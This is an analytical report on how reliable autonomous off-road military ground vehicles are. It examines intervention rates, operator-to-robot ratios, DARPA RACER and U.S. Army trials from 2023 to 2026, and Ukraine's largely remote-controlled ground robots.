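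The intervention count also depends on the safety operator. In *TravSUITE*, Triest, Shaban and colleagues (2026) told their operator to step in only if a collision seemed imminent or the vehicle had stopped making progress. Without a written rule like this, a nervous operator will intervene more often than a calm one with the same software, though the calm one may also allow more damage to the vehicle.

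A chase vehicle, a crewed truck that follows the robot, makes a trial safer but changes what it measures. If the crew stops the robot at the edge of a bog, the log shows one brief intervention. Without the crew, the robot might have sunk and ended its mission. The crew can also help in ways the log doesn't record, such as radioing in an extra waypoint. Once the truck and the robot have driven a route a few times, their wheel tracks mark a safe path for the next run.

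Rehearsal helps the software too. *AnyTraverse* (Sahu, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that asks a human about unfamiliar scenes and remembers the answers. It needed input on about 15 percent of camera frames in new surroundings and on fewer than 5 percent once they were familiar. These requests aren't the same as interventions, but if familiarity cut interventions by the same factor of three, a vehicle with an $M$ of 5 km would appear to have one of 15 km, and its chance of finishing a 15 km run would appear to be 37 percent instead of 5. The Warthog uses teach-and-repeat software, which requires a person to drive the robot along the route first, so its results are weak evidence of how it would perform on a first visit.

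Some runs also go unreported. A vehicle with a 5 percent chance of a clean 15 km run has a 64 percent chance of producing at least one in twenty attempts. If the company publishes a video of that run and doesn't disclose the other nineteen, viewers will get a badly wrong impression of the vehicle's reliability, even though everything in the video is true.

Leaving out runs can be reasonable if the team discloses it. In the physical trials for *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy*, the researchers repeated a run or removed it from the data if they decided that the safety driver had taken over too early. They were comparing two ways of preventing rollovers, and early takeovers would have distorted the comparison. But discarding these runs is a problem for estimating reliability, because nobody knows what the vehicle would have done if the driver had not taken over.

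### The research trials of 2026

Four research papers from 2026 give enough detail for a rough comparison. Three of them report tests of several versions of the software over the same ground, so the table shows their results as a range from best to worst.

| Trial | Vehicle | Course | Average speed | Interventions | Mean distance between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonilla and colleagues | Husky A200, a small wheeled robot | About 1.1 km of forest and gravel | About 2 km/h | 3 to 8 | Roughly 130 to 370 m |
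| Sivaprakasam and colleagues | Yamaha Viking all-terrain vehicle | Five courses, just over 1.5 km in all | Roughly 10 to 17 km/h, including rescues | 2 to 16 | Roughly 90 to 750 m |
| Triest and colleagues | Full-scale all-terrain vehicle | 1.4 km in snow | 16 to 19 km/h | 1 to 4 | 350 m to 1.4 km |
| *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* | Polaris MRZR D4, a light military buggy | 48 runs of about 120 m on one route | 14 to 20 km/h | 1 in all | About 6 km |

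The buggy had a much easier problem than the vehicles it seems to far outperform, because it already had a map of the terrain and obstacles. Satellite positioning located it to within a few centimetres, and it had no sensor for observing the ground. It drove the same route each time, for 20 to 30 seconds, at a fixed speed. It failed once, when it slid sideways after a rough ridge and headed for some trees.

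In the other three trials the vehicles had to judge the ground themselves, and the best result was one intervention in 1.4 km of snow, vegetation and man-made obstacles. The vehicle reached a top speed of about 26 km/h on that run, close to a tank's average speed. That is impressive, but one intervention is very little to calculate from. The true $M$ could plausibly be as low as 250 m or as high as 55 km.

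Small counts also make it hard to tell whether one version is better than another. In the snow, the weakest version needed four interventions and the most cautious one needed one. If the two had been equally reliable, chance would have split five interventions at least that unevenly three times in eight. Sivaprakasam and colleagues found a difference between 16 and 2, which is much more convincing because chance would produce a gap that wide less than once in 500 times. Clustering makes these odds less certain, but not by enough to account for that result.

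These courses are too short to show much about the reliability of combat vehicles, however good the software is. If a vehicle had driven the whole 1.4 km without help, the rule of three would support an $M$ of only about 470 m. Showing an $M$ of 142 km would take about 300 such courses in a row with no intervention.

The figures may understate what the software could do on an ordinary mission. Triest and colleagues placed their waypoints to make the vehicle deal with vegetation and obstacles, and Sivaprakasam and colleagues also deliberately chose awkward goals. A real 15 km route would probably include long, easy stretches. Companies may also have better software than they publish, although people from Field AI helped write both papers.

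Other differences make the trials easier than war. Triest and colleagues drove at their main test site, which had supplied all of the training data, so the software was tested on terrain it had been trained on. All the vehicles were much smaller than those in dispute. The buggy weighs about a ton, while the Army's light RCV could have weighed up to ten. A heavier vehicle can push through bushes that stop a buggy, but it doesn't fit between the same trees, and it may sink where a buggy wouldn't. Its $M$ could be longer or shorter, and only trials with heavy vehicles, such as those of the Army and DARPA, can show which.

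The papers do support a comparison of methods. They also show how far published results are from the reliability an unaided scout would need, since 1.4 km is about a hundredth of 142 km. An optimist can fairly reply that nobody designed these trials to show 142 km, but then the evidence for it has to come from elsewhere.

### How many robots one soldier can run

A robot that needs help every few kilometres can still be useful if giving help is quick. The usual measure is fan-out, the number of robots per operator. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can work before it needs attention. Interaction time is how long the operator then spends on it. Fan-out is

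$$\frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time}} + 1$$

The extra one is the robot the operator is helping while the others drive. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) developed the related idea of neglect tolerance in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* to work out how an operator could use the free time that autonomy creates.

At 20 km/h, a vehicle with an $M$ of 5 km drives for 15 minutes between interventions. If each intervention takes three minutes, one operator can run six vehicles. With an $M$ of 1 km, the vehicle drives for three minutes between interventions, and the operator can run two.

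A fan-out figure can't be interpreted without the robot's speed, because neglect time is measured in minutes rather than kilometres, which favours slow robots. The small Husky needed help about every 370 m, or roughly every ten minutes at 2 km/h. With three-minute rescues, one person could run four of them. The best all-terrain vehicle in the snow went almost four times as far between interventions but was seven times faster, so it would need help about every five minutes and one person could run only two.

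The formula also assumes that no two robots need help at the same time. In practice this will sometimes happen, and one of them will have to wait. If the driving times and rescue times vary randomly around the averages above, a standard queueing calculation shows that only about four of the six robots will be moving at a typical moment. In the case with two robots, the average number moving is below one.

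In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) distinguish how long a robot can manage alone from how long its operator thinks it can, and find that the two most common models overestimate fan-out. An operator who doesn't trust a robot checks on it too early, and one who trusts it too much checks too late and finds it stuck. Clustering makes this worse, because robots that enter the same wood tend to need help at the same time.

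The Army has reportedly used more than one soldier per robot, which is far from having one soldier run six. *Army looks to limit early Robotic Combat Vehicle missions* (Breaking Defense, 2024) describes a demonstration at Fort Irwin in early 2024 in which five soldiers rode in a trailing vehicle to run two prototypes. One drove, and the other four worked in pairs, one pair per robot. In Lacdan's *Army advances human-machine integration tests to enhance, fight with combat units* (2024), Colonel Scott Shaw, who directed the development of manoeuvre capabilities at Fort Moore, also spoke of two soldiers to one robot "in some cases".

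That July, a cavalry platoon tried to run four robots from two control vehicles and found that it needed a third. The subheading of Breaking Defense's *More soldiers, control vehicles may be required* (2024) gives the ratio as three control vehicles for every two robots, but the article and the Army's account both say three for four. The Army did not say how many soldiers sat in each control vehicle. If it was five, as at Fort Irwin, the platoon used fifteen people for four robots.

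These ratios show how much labour autonomy could save, but they are weak evidence of how well it works, because soldiers steered the robots remotely for much of the time. A robot that needs continuous steering has a neglect time of zero, so its fan-out is at most one, even without counting the work of watching its sensors, aiming its weapon and driving the control vehicle. Better driving software would free the person steering but would not reduce that other work.

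In August 2025 Lieutenant General Robert Rasch, who ran the Army office for rapid development of new technology, complained of needing four operators for a single robot. Breaking Defense's *Army negotiating contract for autonomy software for robotic initiative* (2025) reports that he wanted one operator to control four robots and their payloads. An Army official quoted by DefenseScoop had a more modest near-term aim of one operator for two robots.

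Under the simple formula, Rasch's goal requires an $M of 3 km, assuming a speed of 20 km/h, three-minute rescues and payloads that take no attention. That is far easier to reach than the 142 km needed for a dependable unaided scout. Software that just met his goal would finish a 15 km run without help less than 1 percent of the time.

Such software could still save many soldiers work if an operator can reach the robots by radio when they get stuck. At Fort Irwin the control vehicle had to stay within 1,000 to 2,000 m of the robots in the open, and sometimes within 500 m among trees or buildings. A supply robot could often work within those limits, but a scout 12 km ahead would be too far away.

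## Reading the field trials of 2023 to 2026

Although the Army and DARPA have tested heavier vehicles than the university teams have, and over much longer distances, their published accounts are less useful. They describe the place and the tasks and sometimes give a distance, but they leave out the number of interventions, so outsiders can't calculate the mean distance between interventions ($M$).

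It still helps to ask the same questions about every trial: who ran it, over what ground, how far and how fast the vehicles went, who supervised them and what went wrong. It also matters who reported the results, because a company has an obvious reason to omit failures, such as a vehicle that a soldier had to pull out of a ditch, while an evaluator has less.

### RACER's first four experiments

Before RACER, military driving software averaged at most 2.5 m/s, or 9 km/h, over complex off-road ground, according to DARPA's *Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency* (2020). The agency wanted software good enough that only the vehicle, its sensors and safety would limit the speed.

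It then held field experiments about every six months. The figures here for the two experiments at Fort Irwin come from Army Technology, and those for the Texas experiment come from DARPA. Another experiment, at Camp Roberts in California in September 2022, added steeper hills and slippery surfaces.

| Experiment | Ground | Runs | Length of each run | Total distance | Top speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
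| March 2022 | Desert at Fort Irwin, California | More than 40 | 3 km | About 130 km | 32 km/h |
| March 2023 | Desert at Fort Irwin | More than 55 | 6 to 18 km | 396 km | 40 km/h |
| Late 2023 | Brush, trees and creeks in Texas | More than 30 | 5 to 16 km | More than 240 km | 48 km/h |

In March 2023 DARPA ran the two-ton buggies with nobody aboard for the first time. Teams from Carnegie Mellon University, the University of Washington and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory supplied the software, and a safety operator watched from a chase vehicle. The runs were about 6 to 18 km long, so the longest exceeded the 12 to 15 km scouting job that Stuart Young has in mind.

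Few of the runs can have been that long, because the buggies covered 246 miles in all, and 55 runs of 4 miles would account for 220 of those. The buggies averaged 10 mph (16 km/h) over 24.6 hours. That is nearly twice as fast as the older software but well short of the Abrams tank's 28 km/h. Announcements tend to give the top speed, which here was two and a half times the average.

Young said the teams had gone faster while keeping interaction with the vehicles to a minimum. That suggests there was some interaction, but Army Technology's report doesn't include the amount.

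The Texas experiment was a better test because the ground was new to the teams. Neither of the two teams still in the program had driven on those training areas or seen sensor data from them, and DARPA gave them no practice before the official runs. They could improve their software only on site during the experiment. The vehicles had to handle slopes, obstructed ditches and creek crossings, and DARPA reports that they did as well at night as by day. The experiment came closer to the conditions for robust cross-country autonomy than most later trials did.

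But DARPA published neither the number of interventions nor the number of runs that the teams started and failed to complete, and these figures could greatly change the estimate of $M$. If the buggies drove all 240 km without help, the rule of three would support an $M$ of at least 80 km, and a vehicle with an $M$ of 80 km would finish a 15 km scouting run unaided 83 percent of the time. If they needed help once per run on average, $M$ would be about 8 km and the chance about 15 percent. The announcement would be accurate in both cases, as long as a run with one rescue counts as completed.

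The long distances also belong entirely to the light vehicle, because the 12-ton one only followed routes in Texas.

### Breaching and scouting in autumn 2025

By October 2025 soldiers of the 36th Engineer Brigade at Fort Hood, Texas, were operating the heavy vehicle themselves, using it to tow a trailer with a rocket-launched mine-clearing charge. Roaten interviewed soldiers for *DARPA unmanned vehicle undergoes first integration with US Army MICLIC* on 2 October, during rehearsals. Contractors had taught them the basics of the controls in about an hour. Corporal Lameka Bird, who also drives the Army's crewed breaching vehicle, compared operating the robot to a video game.

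The robot had never towed a trailer before. Young told Roaten that this meant adjusting the driving software to keep the vehicle and trailer from flipping over. This is a small example of how a new load can change a problem the software had already solved.

Roaten also reports that the vehicle could navigate between waypoints and that a soldier otherwise steered it with an Xbox-style controller. DARPA later claimed that its vehicles had crossed complex terrain without human intervention in that autumn's tests and demonstrations. The two accounts can both be true if the soldiers used the controller only for jobs such as parking. Neither account includes the distance driven in each mode, the vehicle's speed, the spacing of the waypoints or the number of attempts.

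The brigade had also been rehearsing since 1 October for a demonstration at the end of the month, so the final run was hardly a test on unfamiliar ground. That matters less for breaching than for scouting, because a breaching robot may only need to drive a short distance under close supervision, and that would still keep a crew away from the minefield.

The trial in November 2025 was harder because it had a live opponent. The 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment plays the enemy for units training at Fort Irwin. In a force-on-force exercise, its scouts sent RACER buggies with surveillance sensors on long-range reconnaissance. DARPA says the scouts had never had this capability before.

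Sergeant First Class Gavin Ros called it "a great system" and said it was working very well for what his unit needed. His account is more reliable than a program manager's because he used the robot in an exercise. But DARPA chose the quotation, and a soldier can be pleased with a vehicle that he sometimes has to rescue. The agency did not report how far the buggies went, whether the other side found them, or how many returned without help.

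The RACER teams had also been to Fort Irwin in March 2022 and March 2023. It isn't clear whether the software was trained on data from those visits. If it was, the 2023 Texas experiment would still be the better evidence about new terrain, even though it is two years older and had no enemy.

Young's claim that retraining the software for a new environment now takes a day needs separate measurements. The obvious test is to drive the same course before and after a day of retraining and count the interventions each time. DARPA's announcement contains no such comparison.

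Before the day of retraining begins, somebody has to collect images and sensor data from the new environment, which is easy on a friendly training area and very hard 12 km behind enemy lines. Fast retraining would be extremely valuable if a few hours of driving on the near side of the front provided enough data, but it will do little for a scout if the software needs data from the ground the robot will cross.

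### What the Army's evaluators found in 2024

In June 2024, about half a year after the Texas experiment, the Army assessed commercial driving software at Fort Cavazos (now Fort Hood again), with much worse results. Major General Glenn Dean, who ran the Army's office for ground combat systems, said that industry was nowhere near where people thought. He gave Defense News the details later that year.

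One robot had to go down a series of switchbacks to cross a creek at the bottom of a hill. "It couldn't navigate the switchbacks," Dean said. The robots also had trouble with dips in the ground, because their sensors could not always distinguish a puddle from a cliff. He thought people had intervened too much during the evaluation, but he still preferred this to steering a robot remotely the whole time.

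He also said that the evaluations so far had taken place on trails and unimproved roads, not truly off-road. On a trail, somebody has already found a route and vehicles have already crossed the ground, so a robot that needs too much help there would presumably need more on an open hillside.

The switchbacks are probably hard for the same reason as a wall of trees, since the path down keeps turning away from the goal. The trouble with dips is the negative obstacle problem, and too much caution about them is also a problem because it slows the vehicle. *Model Predictive Control for Aggressive Driving Over Uneven Terrain* (2023) describes tests on a vehicle that normally drove at 7 to 10 m/s but had to slow to between 1 and 3 m/s to cross a ditch safely. The researchers therefore counted detections of ditches that weren't there as a separate kind of error. Software that mistook every puddle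 for a steep drop would rarely wreck a vehicle, but it would be far too slow for a tank unit.

Oddly, one trial in Texas went very well and another went very badly only months later. Some of the difference may come from the companies involved. Defense News names Forterra, Kodiak Robotics and Overland AI as the three companies working with the Army on this software. Only Overland AI belonged to a RACER team. The U.S. Army records a joint field experiment with Overland AI, Dean's office and DARPA in the same month. That experiment may have been part of the assessment. Dean did not name the company whose robot failed on the hill.

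The two accounts also cover different outcomes, because DARPA counted the runs that its teams completed while Dean described failures. A fleet that needed help every 8 km could have produced both the 30 completed runs that DARPA announced and the failures that Dean described.

Dean also had a stake in the answer. His office was building the RCV around the Army's own driving software despite the companies' objections, and Breaking Defense reported in the summer of 2024 that a Senate committee wanted the Army to look again at commercial products. His decision looked better if industry was far behind. But he was also responsible for getting the RCV into service, and he gained nothing by announcing that its most important technology didn't work. His examples were specific, which makes them easier to check than a general complaint. His account seems credible as a description of that test, but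 less so as a judgment of the whole industry.

He had not changed his mind by November. Minadeo (2024), in *Army Robotic Combat Vehicle faces a challenge on two fronts*, quotes him calling the technology "not that great" and complaining of many interventions by soldiers who had to take control. The Army planned to repeat its evaluation in December 2024 and regularly after that. A rerun on the same hill, with interventions counted the same way, would measure progress about as directly as possible.

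Soldiers at Fort Irwin found a weakness in 2024 that had nothing to do with perception. Colonel Kevin Bradley, who led combat vehicle modernisation at Army Futures Command, told Defense News that one unit's control vehicle looked different from everything else in the formation. The opposing force found it "very easy to target" and went after it to get at the robots. Good video also used so much bandwidth that it limited how far away the robots could work. Both problems would shrink if the robots needed less supervision.

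Bradley nevertheless thought that the robots had helped, especially by keeping watch for long periods at observation and security posts. A robot at such a post is parked most of the time, so it can be useful even if it has very little cross-country autonomy. A favourable report on its usefulness is therefore not evidence about how well it drives itself.

### Trucks on Saudi highways

The truck convoy at Native Fury, an exercise in Saudi Arabia in spring 2024, has little bearing on this dispute because the trucks drove on highways. Its failures were still among the most embarrassing of the period. A safety operator had to sit at the wheel at all times, escort vehicles went with the convoy, and the trucks had to keep their speed down. Even so, the software mistook speed bumps and bridges for obstacles, and the trucks stopped or dropped out of robotic mode so that a human could drive.

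Captain Nathan Amos, who led the work on transport vehicles for the Army's command in the region, told Breaking Defense that the software had "a lot of, kind of, bugs". He thought many of the errors would have disappeared if the software and hardware had been properly matched. Marine Colonel Joseph Garaux said it was not "the most amazing technological breakthrough ever", but believed it was moving in a good direction.

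The convoy performed poorly on an easy task, using software called the Robotic Technology Kernel that the Army itself had been developing for more than 12 years. The software had its first real test only in 2023, at a base in Kuwait, and the trucks in Saudi Arabia used an updated version. The Army was already retiring the trucks' leader-follower system, and it has since dropped the software too. The convoy is therefore good evidence about how the Army had developed software and the need to test it outside the laboratory much sooner, but weak evidence about what Forterra's or Overland AI's software can do on a hillside in 2026.

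### The exercises of 2025 and 2026

From the middle of 2025 onwards, most of the evidence comes from exercises in which soldiers used companies' vehicles alongside their usual equipment.

| Date and place | Vehicles | Tasks | Main source of the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported June 2025 | Two Overland AI ULTRAs | 15 missions by engineers and paratroopers | Company |
| March 2026, Vilseck, Germany | Polaris vehicles with software from three companies | Competition on supply, scouting and evacuating casualties | Trade press |
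| Reported April 2026, Fort Polk, Louisiana | Four ULTRAs | Supply, scouting and moving a command post | Company |
| Spring 2026, Fort Polk | UGVs and drones with the 101st Airborne Division | Breaching enemy defences | Brigade commander |
| April to May 2026, Morocco | Two ULTRAs | Breaching, covering fire and laying munitions | Company |
| Reported August 2026, Fort Irwin | Eight ARX Robotics GEREONs | Project Convergence, a multinational experiment | Company |
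| August 2026, Fort Bragg, North Carolina | "Semi-autonomous" vehicles | Clearing obstacles | Army |
| October 2026, Fort Knox, Kentucky | Four RACER vehicles | Finding targets together | DARPA and reporters |

Overland AI reported the most interesting distances in a release on ASDNews about its month with the 82nd Airborne Division at Fort Polk, where an opposing force fights visiting brigades. According to the company, soldiers sent supplies 8 km to a sniper team while the opposing force was active in the area, and used a second vehicle as a decoy. Three vehicles also covered 12 km to help move the brigade's command post. On another mission, a vehicle scouted a route and found obstacles, which helped the engineers plan their breach.

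The 12 km trip is as long as the shorter of Young's scouting jobs. If all three vehicles completed it without help, they covered 36 km between them, which would support an $M$ of at least 12 km. A vehicle with an $M$ of 5 km would complete the trip without help only 9 percent of the time, and three such vehicles would all do so less than once in a thousand attempts. The release could therefore have been valuable evidence if it had included the number of interventions.

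It would also have needed a description of the route. Command posts often move along roads or tracks, and in a convoy the vehicles behind can follow the one in front. The company calls the move an autonomous convoy, which could mean either a difficult drive through the woods or an easy one down a track.

Overland AI also reports that its vehicles cut resupply times by about half. This doesn't show how well the software drove, because a remote-controlled buggy might have saved as much time. The figure may well be right, though, and a brigade commander has good reason to care about it.

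The company's earlier trials included too few missions to establish high reliability. Mackenzie (2025), in *Autonomous Tactical Vehicles Deployed for Live Mission Trials*, reports that soldiers from three engineer brigades and an airborne brigade carried out 15 missions with two ULTRAs. Even if all 15 succeeded, we could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the vehicles succeed more than about 82 percent of the time. That might be good enough for carrying water, but a commander would want a higher success rate from a vehicle that clears the way for an attack.

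Two ULTRAs worked with American paratroopers, engineers and Marines in the African Lion exercise in Morocco. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Overland AI demonstrates autonomous maneuver and battlefield networking in joint military exercise* describes a counterattack in which one vehicle provided covering fire from a remotely operated weapon while the other cleared barbed wire. Overland AI says the vehicles "navigated" berms, anti-vehicle ditches, tank walls and minefields.

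That verb could mean crossing a ditch, going around it or driving through a gap that engineers had just made. Crossing a ditch dug to stop vehicles would be a remarkable achievement for such a light machine, while using a gap would be routine. The account gives no distances or interventions that would help show which happened.

Press coverage of Project Convergence described the same event in different terms. The month-long experiment at Fort Irwin tested more than 100 technologies with forces from five countries. Defence Leaders' *ARX Robotics UGVs Prove Combat-Ready in Largest Project Convergence Exercise Yet* drew on a statement from the vehicles' maker. Singsit (2026), in *ARX Robotics validates GEREON autonomous fleet in major US Army trials*, wrote more modestly of their "operational potential". An exercise with so many new machines can show whether a robot works with the other participants'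 radios and plans, but it is poorly suited to measuring how well the robot drives.

Soldiers' accounts of these exercises are less common. The commander of a brigade in the 101st Airborne Division told Breaking Defense that his unit had carried out a successful breach with drones and UGVs while the soldiers waited behind. He had no vehicle to sell, but commanders also like to report that their experiments worked. "Successful" here means that the robots dealt with the defences, which they could have done under remote control.

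The Army can be more cautious than the companies in describing these systems. The U.S. Army's *XVIII Airborne Corps Tests Emerging Autonomous Attritable Systems for Today's Battlefield* calls the systems autonomous in its title, but a photo caption describes the vehicles at Fort Bragg as "semi-autonomous". Jonathan Fauth, who planned the July 2025 exercise in the country of Georgia where Overland AI showed a prototype, described the purpose of exercises to Joint Base San Antonio: "We break something, we fix it, then we come back and do it again." If exercises work this way, a record that lists no failures is probably incomplete.

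A competition should reveal more because the companies face the same judges. Dataspeed, Forterra and Overland AI took part in one that the Army finished in Vilseck, Germany, in March 2026. They fitted their software to different Polaris models, according to Defence Blog's *U.S. Army tests Polaris autonomous ground vehicles in Germany*, so any difference in performance could be partly due to the vehicle. The Army's UxS comparison avoids this problem by giving every company the same model.

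Later in the year the Army held a live-fire demonstration in Germany. Singsit (2026), in *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany*, describes how the Army combined drone strikes, UGVs and existing missile systems to explore options for future units. Such a demonstration can show that these weapons work together, but it is less suited to testing long drives over unknown ground, because the people in charge have to know where an armed vehicle is going.

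### Four vehicles at Fort Knox

DARPA's experiment of 15 October 2026 was more ambitious in that the vehicles had to work as a team. *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026) describes how one vehicle climbed a hill while the other three waited. It detected a possible target halfway up and stopped. Two more then moved forward in support, and a simulated rocket hit a target about 270 m away.

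A human operator could review what the vehicles had found and decide whether to launch an explosive drone. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* also reports that a person had to approve any attack. Campbell and Slayton say the experiment was wanted by US European Command, which was interested in sending robots ahead of American troops, but Tom's Hardware says it was wanted by European allies.

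One operator supervised all four vehicles, but in the episode that Campbell and Slayton describe, three of them were parked at first and so couldn't get stuck. The episode therefore doesn't demonstrate a fan-out of four, although the ratio seems to match the one Lieutenant General Rasch wanted in 2025 and to improve greatly on the five soldiers who ran two robots at Fort Irwin in early 2024. To demonstrate it, the operator would have to keep all four vehicles working until some needed help, and preferably until two needed it at once.

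The vehicles also had satellite images, which guided the first one up the hill and helped to locate targets. Such images could help software plan a route past the next treeline, where the vehicle's sensors can't reach. But success with them would not show that a vehicle can do as well without advance information about the ground. The images also go out of date. They won't show a trench that the enemy dug last night, and a ditch may have filled with water since the satellite passed.

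Jason Gregory, DARPA's deputy program manager, said the event aimed to discover "potential operational value and relevant technical challenges". It is reasonable to judge it by that aim. Coordinating several vehicles is useful to try, but is a different problem from getting one vehicle reliably across 15 km of country.

### What changed between 2024 and 2026

The clearest change is in who operates the vehicles. DARPA's buggies were already driving with nobody aboard in March 2023, but engineers from the research teams were running them. By late 2025 soldiers were operating RACER's vehicles, at Fort Hood after about an hour of instruction and at Fort Irwin against a live opponent. Several brigades have now given such vehicles real jobs in their plans. This is modest evidence that the driving has improved, since brigades would have been unlikely to do this so often with machines that got stuck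 every few hundred metres.

Some other evidence points the same way. In December 2025 Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, thought some vendors were very good off road. No senior Army official in charge of these programs was saying that in 2024. The 2026 research papers also describe software that sees farther ahead, which removed most of the interventions in tests by Sivaprakasam and colleagues. A vehicle with that ability should have a better chance on Dean's switchbacks.

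But the people reporting the results changed as well. Officers who were evaluating software or trying to use it reported the failures of 2024. DARPA, which was looking for someone to take over its work, and companies with vehicles to sell reported most of the successes of 2025 and 2026. If Overland AI had written the report on Fort Cavazos and Dean had written the one on the 82nd Airborne's exercise, the trend might look quite different. No one can separate real progress from the change in who reported it without a test that the Army repeats on the same ground and reports in the same way.

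The vehicles also became smaller. Dean was looking for software for an RCV of up to 10 tons. An ULTRA weighs 3,500 pounds fully loaded, less than a fifth of that. Its record is relevant to supply and light scouting, and the software may well transfer, but soft ground and narrow gaps cause different problems for a heavier machine. The breach at Fort Hood is still the main evidence from these years' trials on a combat-sized vehicle.

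The record also doesn't show how the vehicles perform in bad conditions. Much of the driving took place in the deserts of California and Morocco, where deep mud is rare. Neither Overland AI's release about Fort Polk nor the report from Morocco describes what a vehicle did when it lost GPS or its data link. Later trials should widen the range of conditions. Harper (2026), in *U.S. military gearing up for unmanned ground vehicle demo*, reported that the Pentagon had scheduled a joint demonstration in North Dakota for mid-October 2026, and the Arctic supply trials that Peck describes were due in December.

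The missing intervention counts are the easiest gap to fill. Bonilla and colleagues counted every interval in which the operator switched off autonomous driving, whatever the reason, and a vehicle's computer could log these intervals automatically. DARPA very probably has such figures already. In 2024 Young said that the second phase of RACER had goals for higher average speeds "at lower intervention rates", and the agency could not have judged its teams against those goals without measuring the rates. In its January 2026 announcement, DARPA offers private equity firms "proven and adaptable technology" but does not give the rates.

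## What ground robots used in war show about autonomy

Both sides of the dispute cite Ukraine, where ground robots now complete tens of thousands of missions a month. Optimists point out that the army there no longer waits for perfect machines before using them, and sceptics reply that people steer nearly all of the robots. Both are right about the facts but disagree about what they imply for autonomy.

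### Orders, missions and losses

*Networked for War*, from the Modern War Institute, reports that Ukrainian industry delivered 15,000 UGVs to front-line units in 2025, up from 2,000 in 2024. LB.ua's *Defence Ministry* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the ministry had contracted more than 22,000 for the year, almost twice its 2025 total. The two sets of figures don't match exactly, partly because units also order robots themselves through an online marketplace.

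Use has grown even faster. The Insider's *Robots in arms* reports 2,900 missions for November 2025. The ministry counted 7,511 in January 2026, 19,969 in July and a record 31,398 in October. The October figure comes from Farrell (2026), *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*.

These totals come from a scheme in which units document successful missions to earn points they can spend on equipment. Failed missions earn nothing, so the totals can't yield a success rate. The government announced points for supply runs only in September 2025, so some of the early growth may reflect better record-keeping.

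Ground robots in the war mostly carry things. Farrell describes the vast majority of missions as simple supply runs, while an officer quoted by The Insider puts supply and evacuation at 47 percent and engineering jobs such as minelaying at about 25 percent. Russian drones have made the roads near the front too dangerous for crewed vehicles, and in Pokrovsk and Myrnohrad robots have handled 90 percent of logistics.

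Reported losses imply that the chance of losing a robot on any one mission ranges from about 3 to 50 percent. A supply robot near Pokrovsk lasted two sorties on average, according to The Insider. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine deploys combat robots into kill zone* reports that a robot near the front line lasts five to ten missions. A company commander in the 92nd Assault Brigade told Small Wars Journal (2025) that his unit had lost two robots in its last 60 missions. The Pokrovsk figure can't be typical of the whole front, because at that rate October's missions would have used up more than 15,000 robots, or about 70 percent of the ministry's order for the year.

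Counts of destroyed robots are even less reliable. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, notes that the Ukrainian General Staff's tally since 2022 was only 3,213. Some of the 4,000 may have survived being hit, or two units may have reported the same robot. Analysts who include only losses visible in photographs and videos had counted 71 Russian and 207 Ukrainian robots lost by April.

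None of this measures driving. Russian drones destroy most of the Ukrainian robots, and a perfect driver would lose many of them too.

### Who is steering

The ministry's totals don't separate missions in which a person drove the robot from those in which software did. But RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) describes the robots as remotely operated and says they therefore do not drastically reduce the number of people an army needs. In UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine Builds Its Ground Robots for the Kill Zone*, a co-founder of RoverTech, a leading Ukrainian maker, calls his machines "avatars".

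The best clue to how many missions software has driven is a claim by Tencore, which makes a small tracked carrier called the TerMIT and a self-driving kit for it. Tencore says that a mission in late August 2026 was the world's first military operation with AI-controlled ground vehicles, according to Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026). A few weeks before making that claim, the company had called the mission only "maybe" the first, as Katola (2026) notes in *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*. If the mission was the first, or one of the first, software drove very few of the roughly 86,000 ground-robot missions that Ukrainian crews had logged that year by the end of July.

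The August route took 17 hours, but Tencore did not give the distance or the number of interventions. Off road, the kit looks for a passable route or for tracks that other vehicles have left, and it uses a thermal camera at night. Following tracks is easier than crossing untouched country. Tencore, which makes the most advanced system reported in combat, does not claim to have cross-country autonomy yet. It told Militarnyi that it was still working on driving without an operator, a radio link or GPS, and that most of the missions customers ask for require this.

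A National Guard unit came closer on distance. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*, reports that its robot covered almost 20 km with nobody steering. If nobody intervened, the rule of three would support a mean distance between interventions ($M$) of more than 6 km on that route. However, the troops had scanned the route beforehand, so the robot had a map, which cross-country autonomy must do without. Supply crews might not mind needing a map, because they often drive the same route repeatedly, but one new shell crater could make it wrong. There is no good evidence that any Ukrainian unit routinely sends robots across unmapped country unaided.

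Crews have instead concentrated on maintaining the link. They switch between Starlink satellite terminals, radio, fibre-optic cable and relay drones, depending on range, terrain and jamming. Each has drawbacks. Starlink, for example, sometimes delivers as little as 10 megabits per second, which makes for poor video. Vadym Burukin, who runs a drone start-up, says in *SpaceX Starlink internet isn’t fast enough for Ukraine’s combat robots* that fast driving needs at least 30 frames per second, and that a driver with ten may well drive into a minefield or a tree. At 28 km/h, an Abrams tank's average speed across country, a vehicle moves nearly 80 cm between frames at ten frames per second.

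Jammers can't disrupt signals sent through a fibre-optic cable, but the cables caught on debris and vegetation when Ukrainian engineers tested them on seven robot models, according to Euromaidan Press' *TWZ* (2025). When jamming blocks GPS, some crews steer using video from a small drone overhead, as CEPA's *Mechanical Medics Transform Ukraine’s Frontline* describes. One such crew recovered a broken-down robot with another that had a hook welded to it, though the driver needed several attempts to latch on.

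Russia began experimenting earlier, testing the Uran-6 and the armed Uran-9 in Syria in the mid-2010s. The Insider reports that this experience informed more advanced models such as the Kuryer. The Kuryer, a small tracked platform much like the TerMIT, has become one of the most common robots in the Russian army. A decade after the Syrian tests, Russian crews still depended on a control link.

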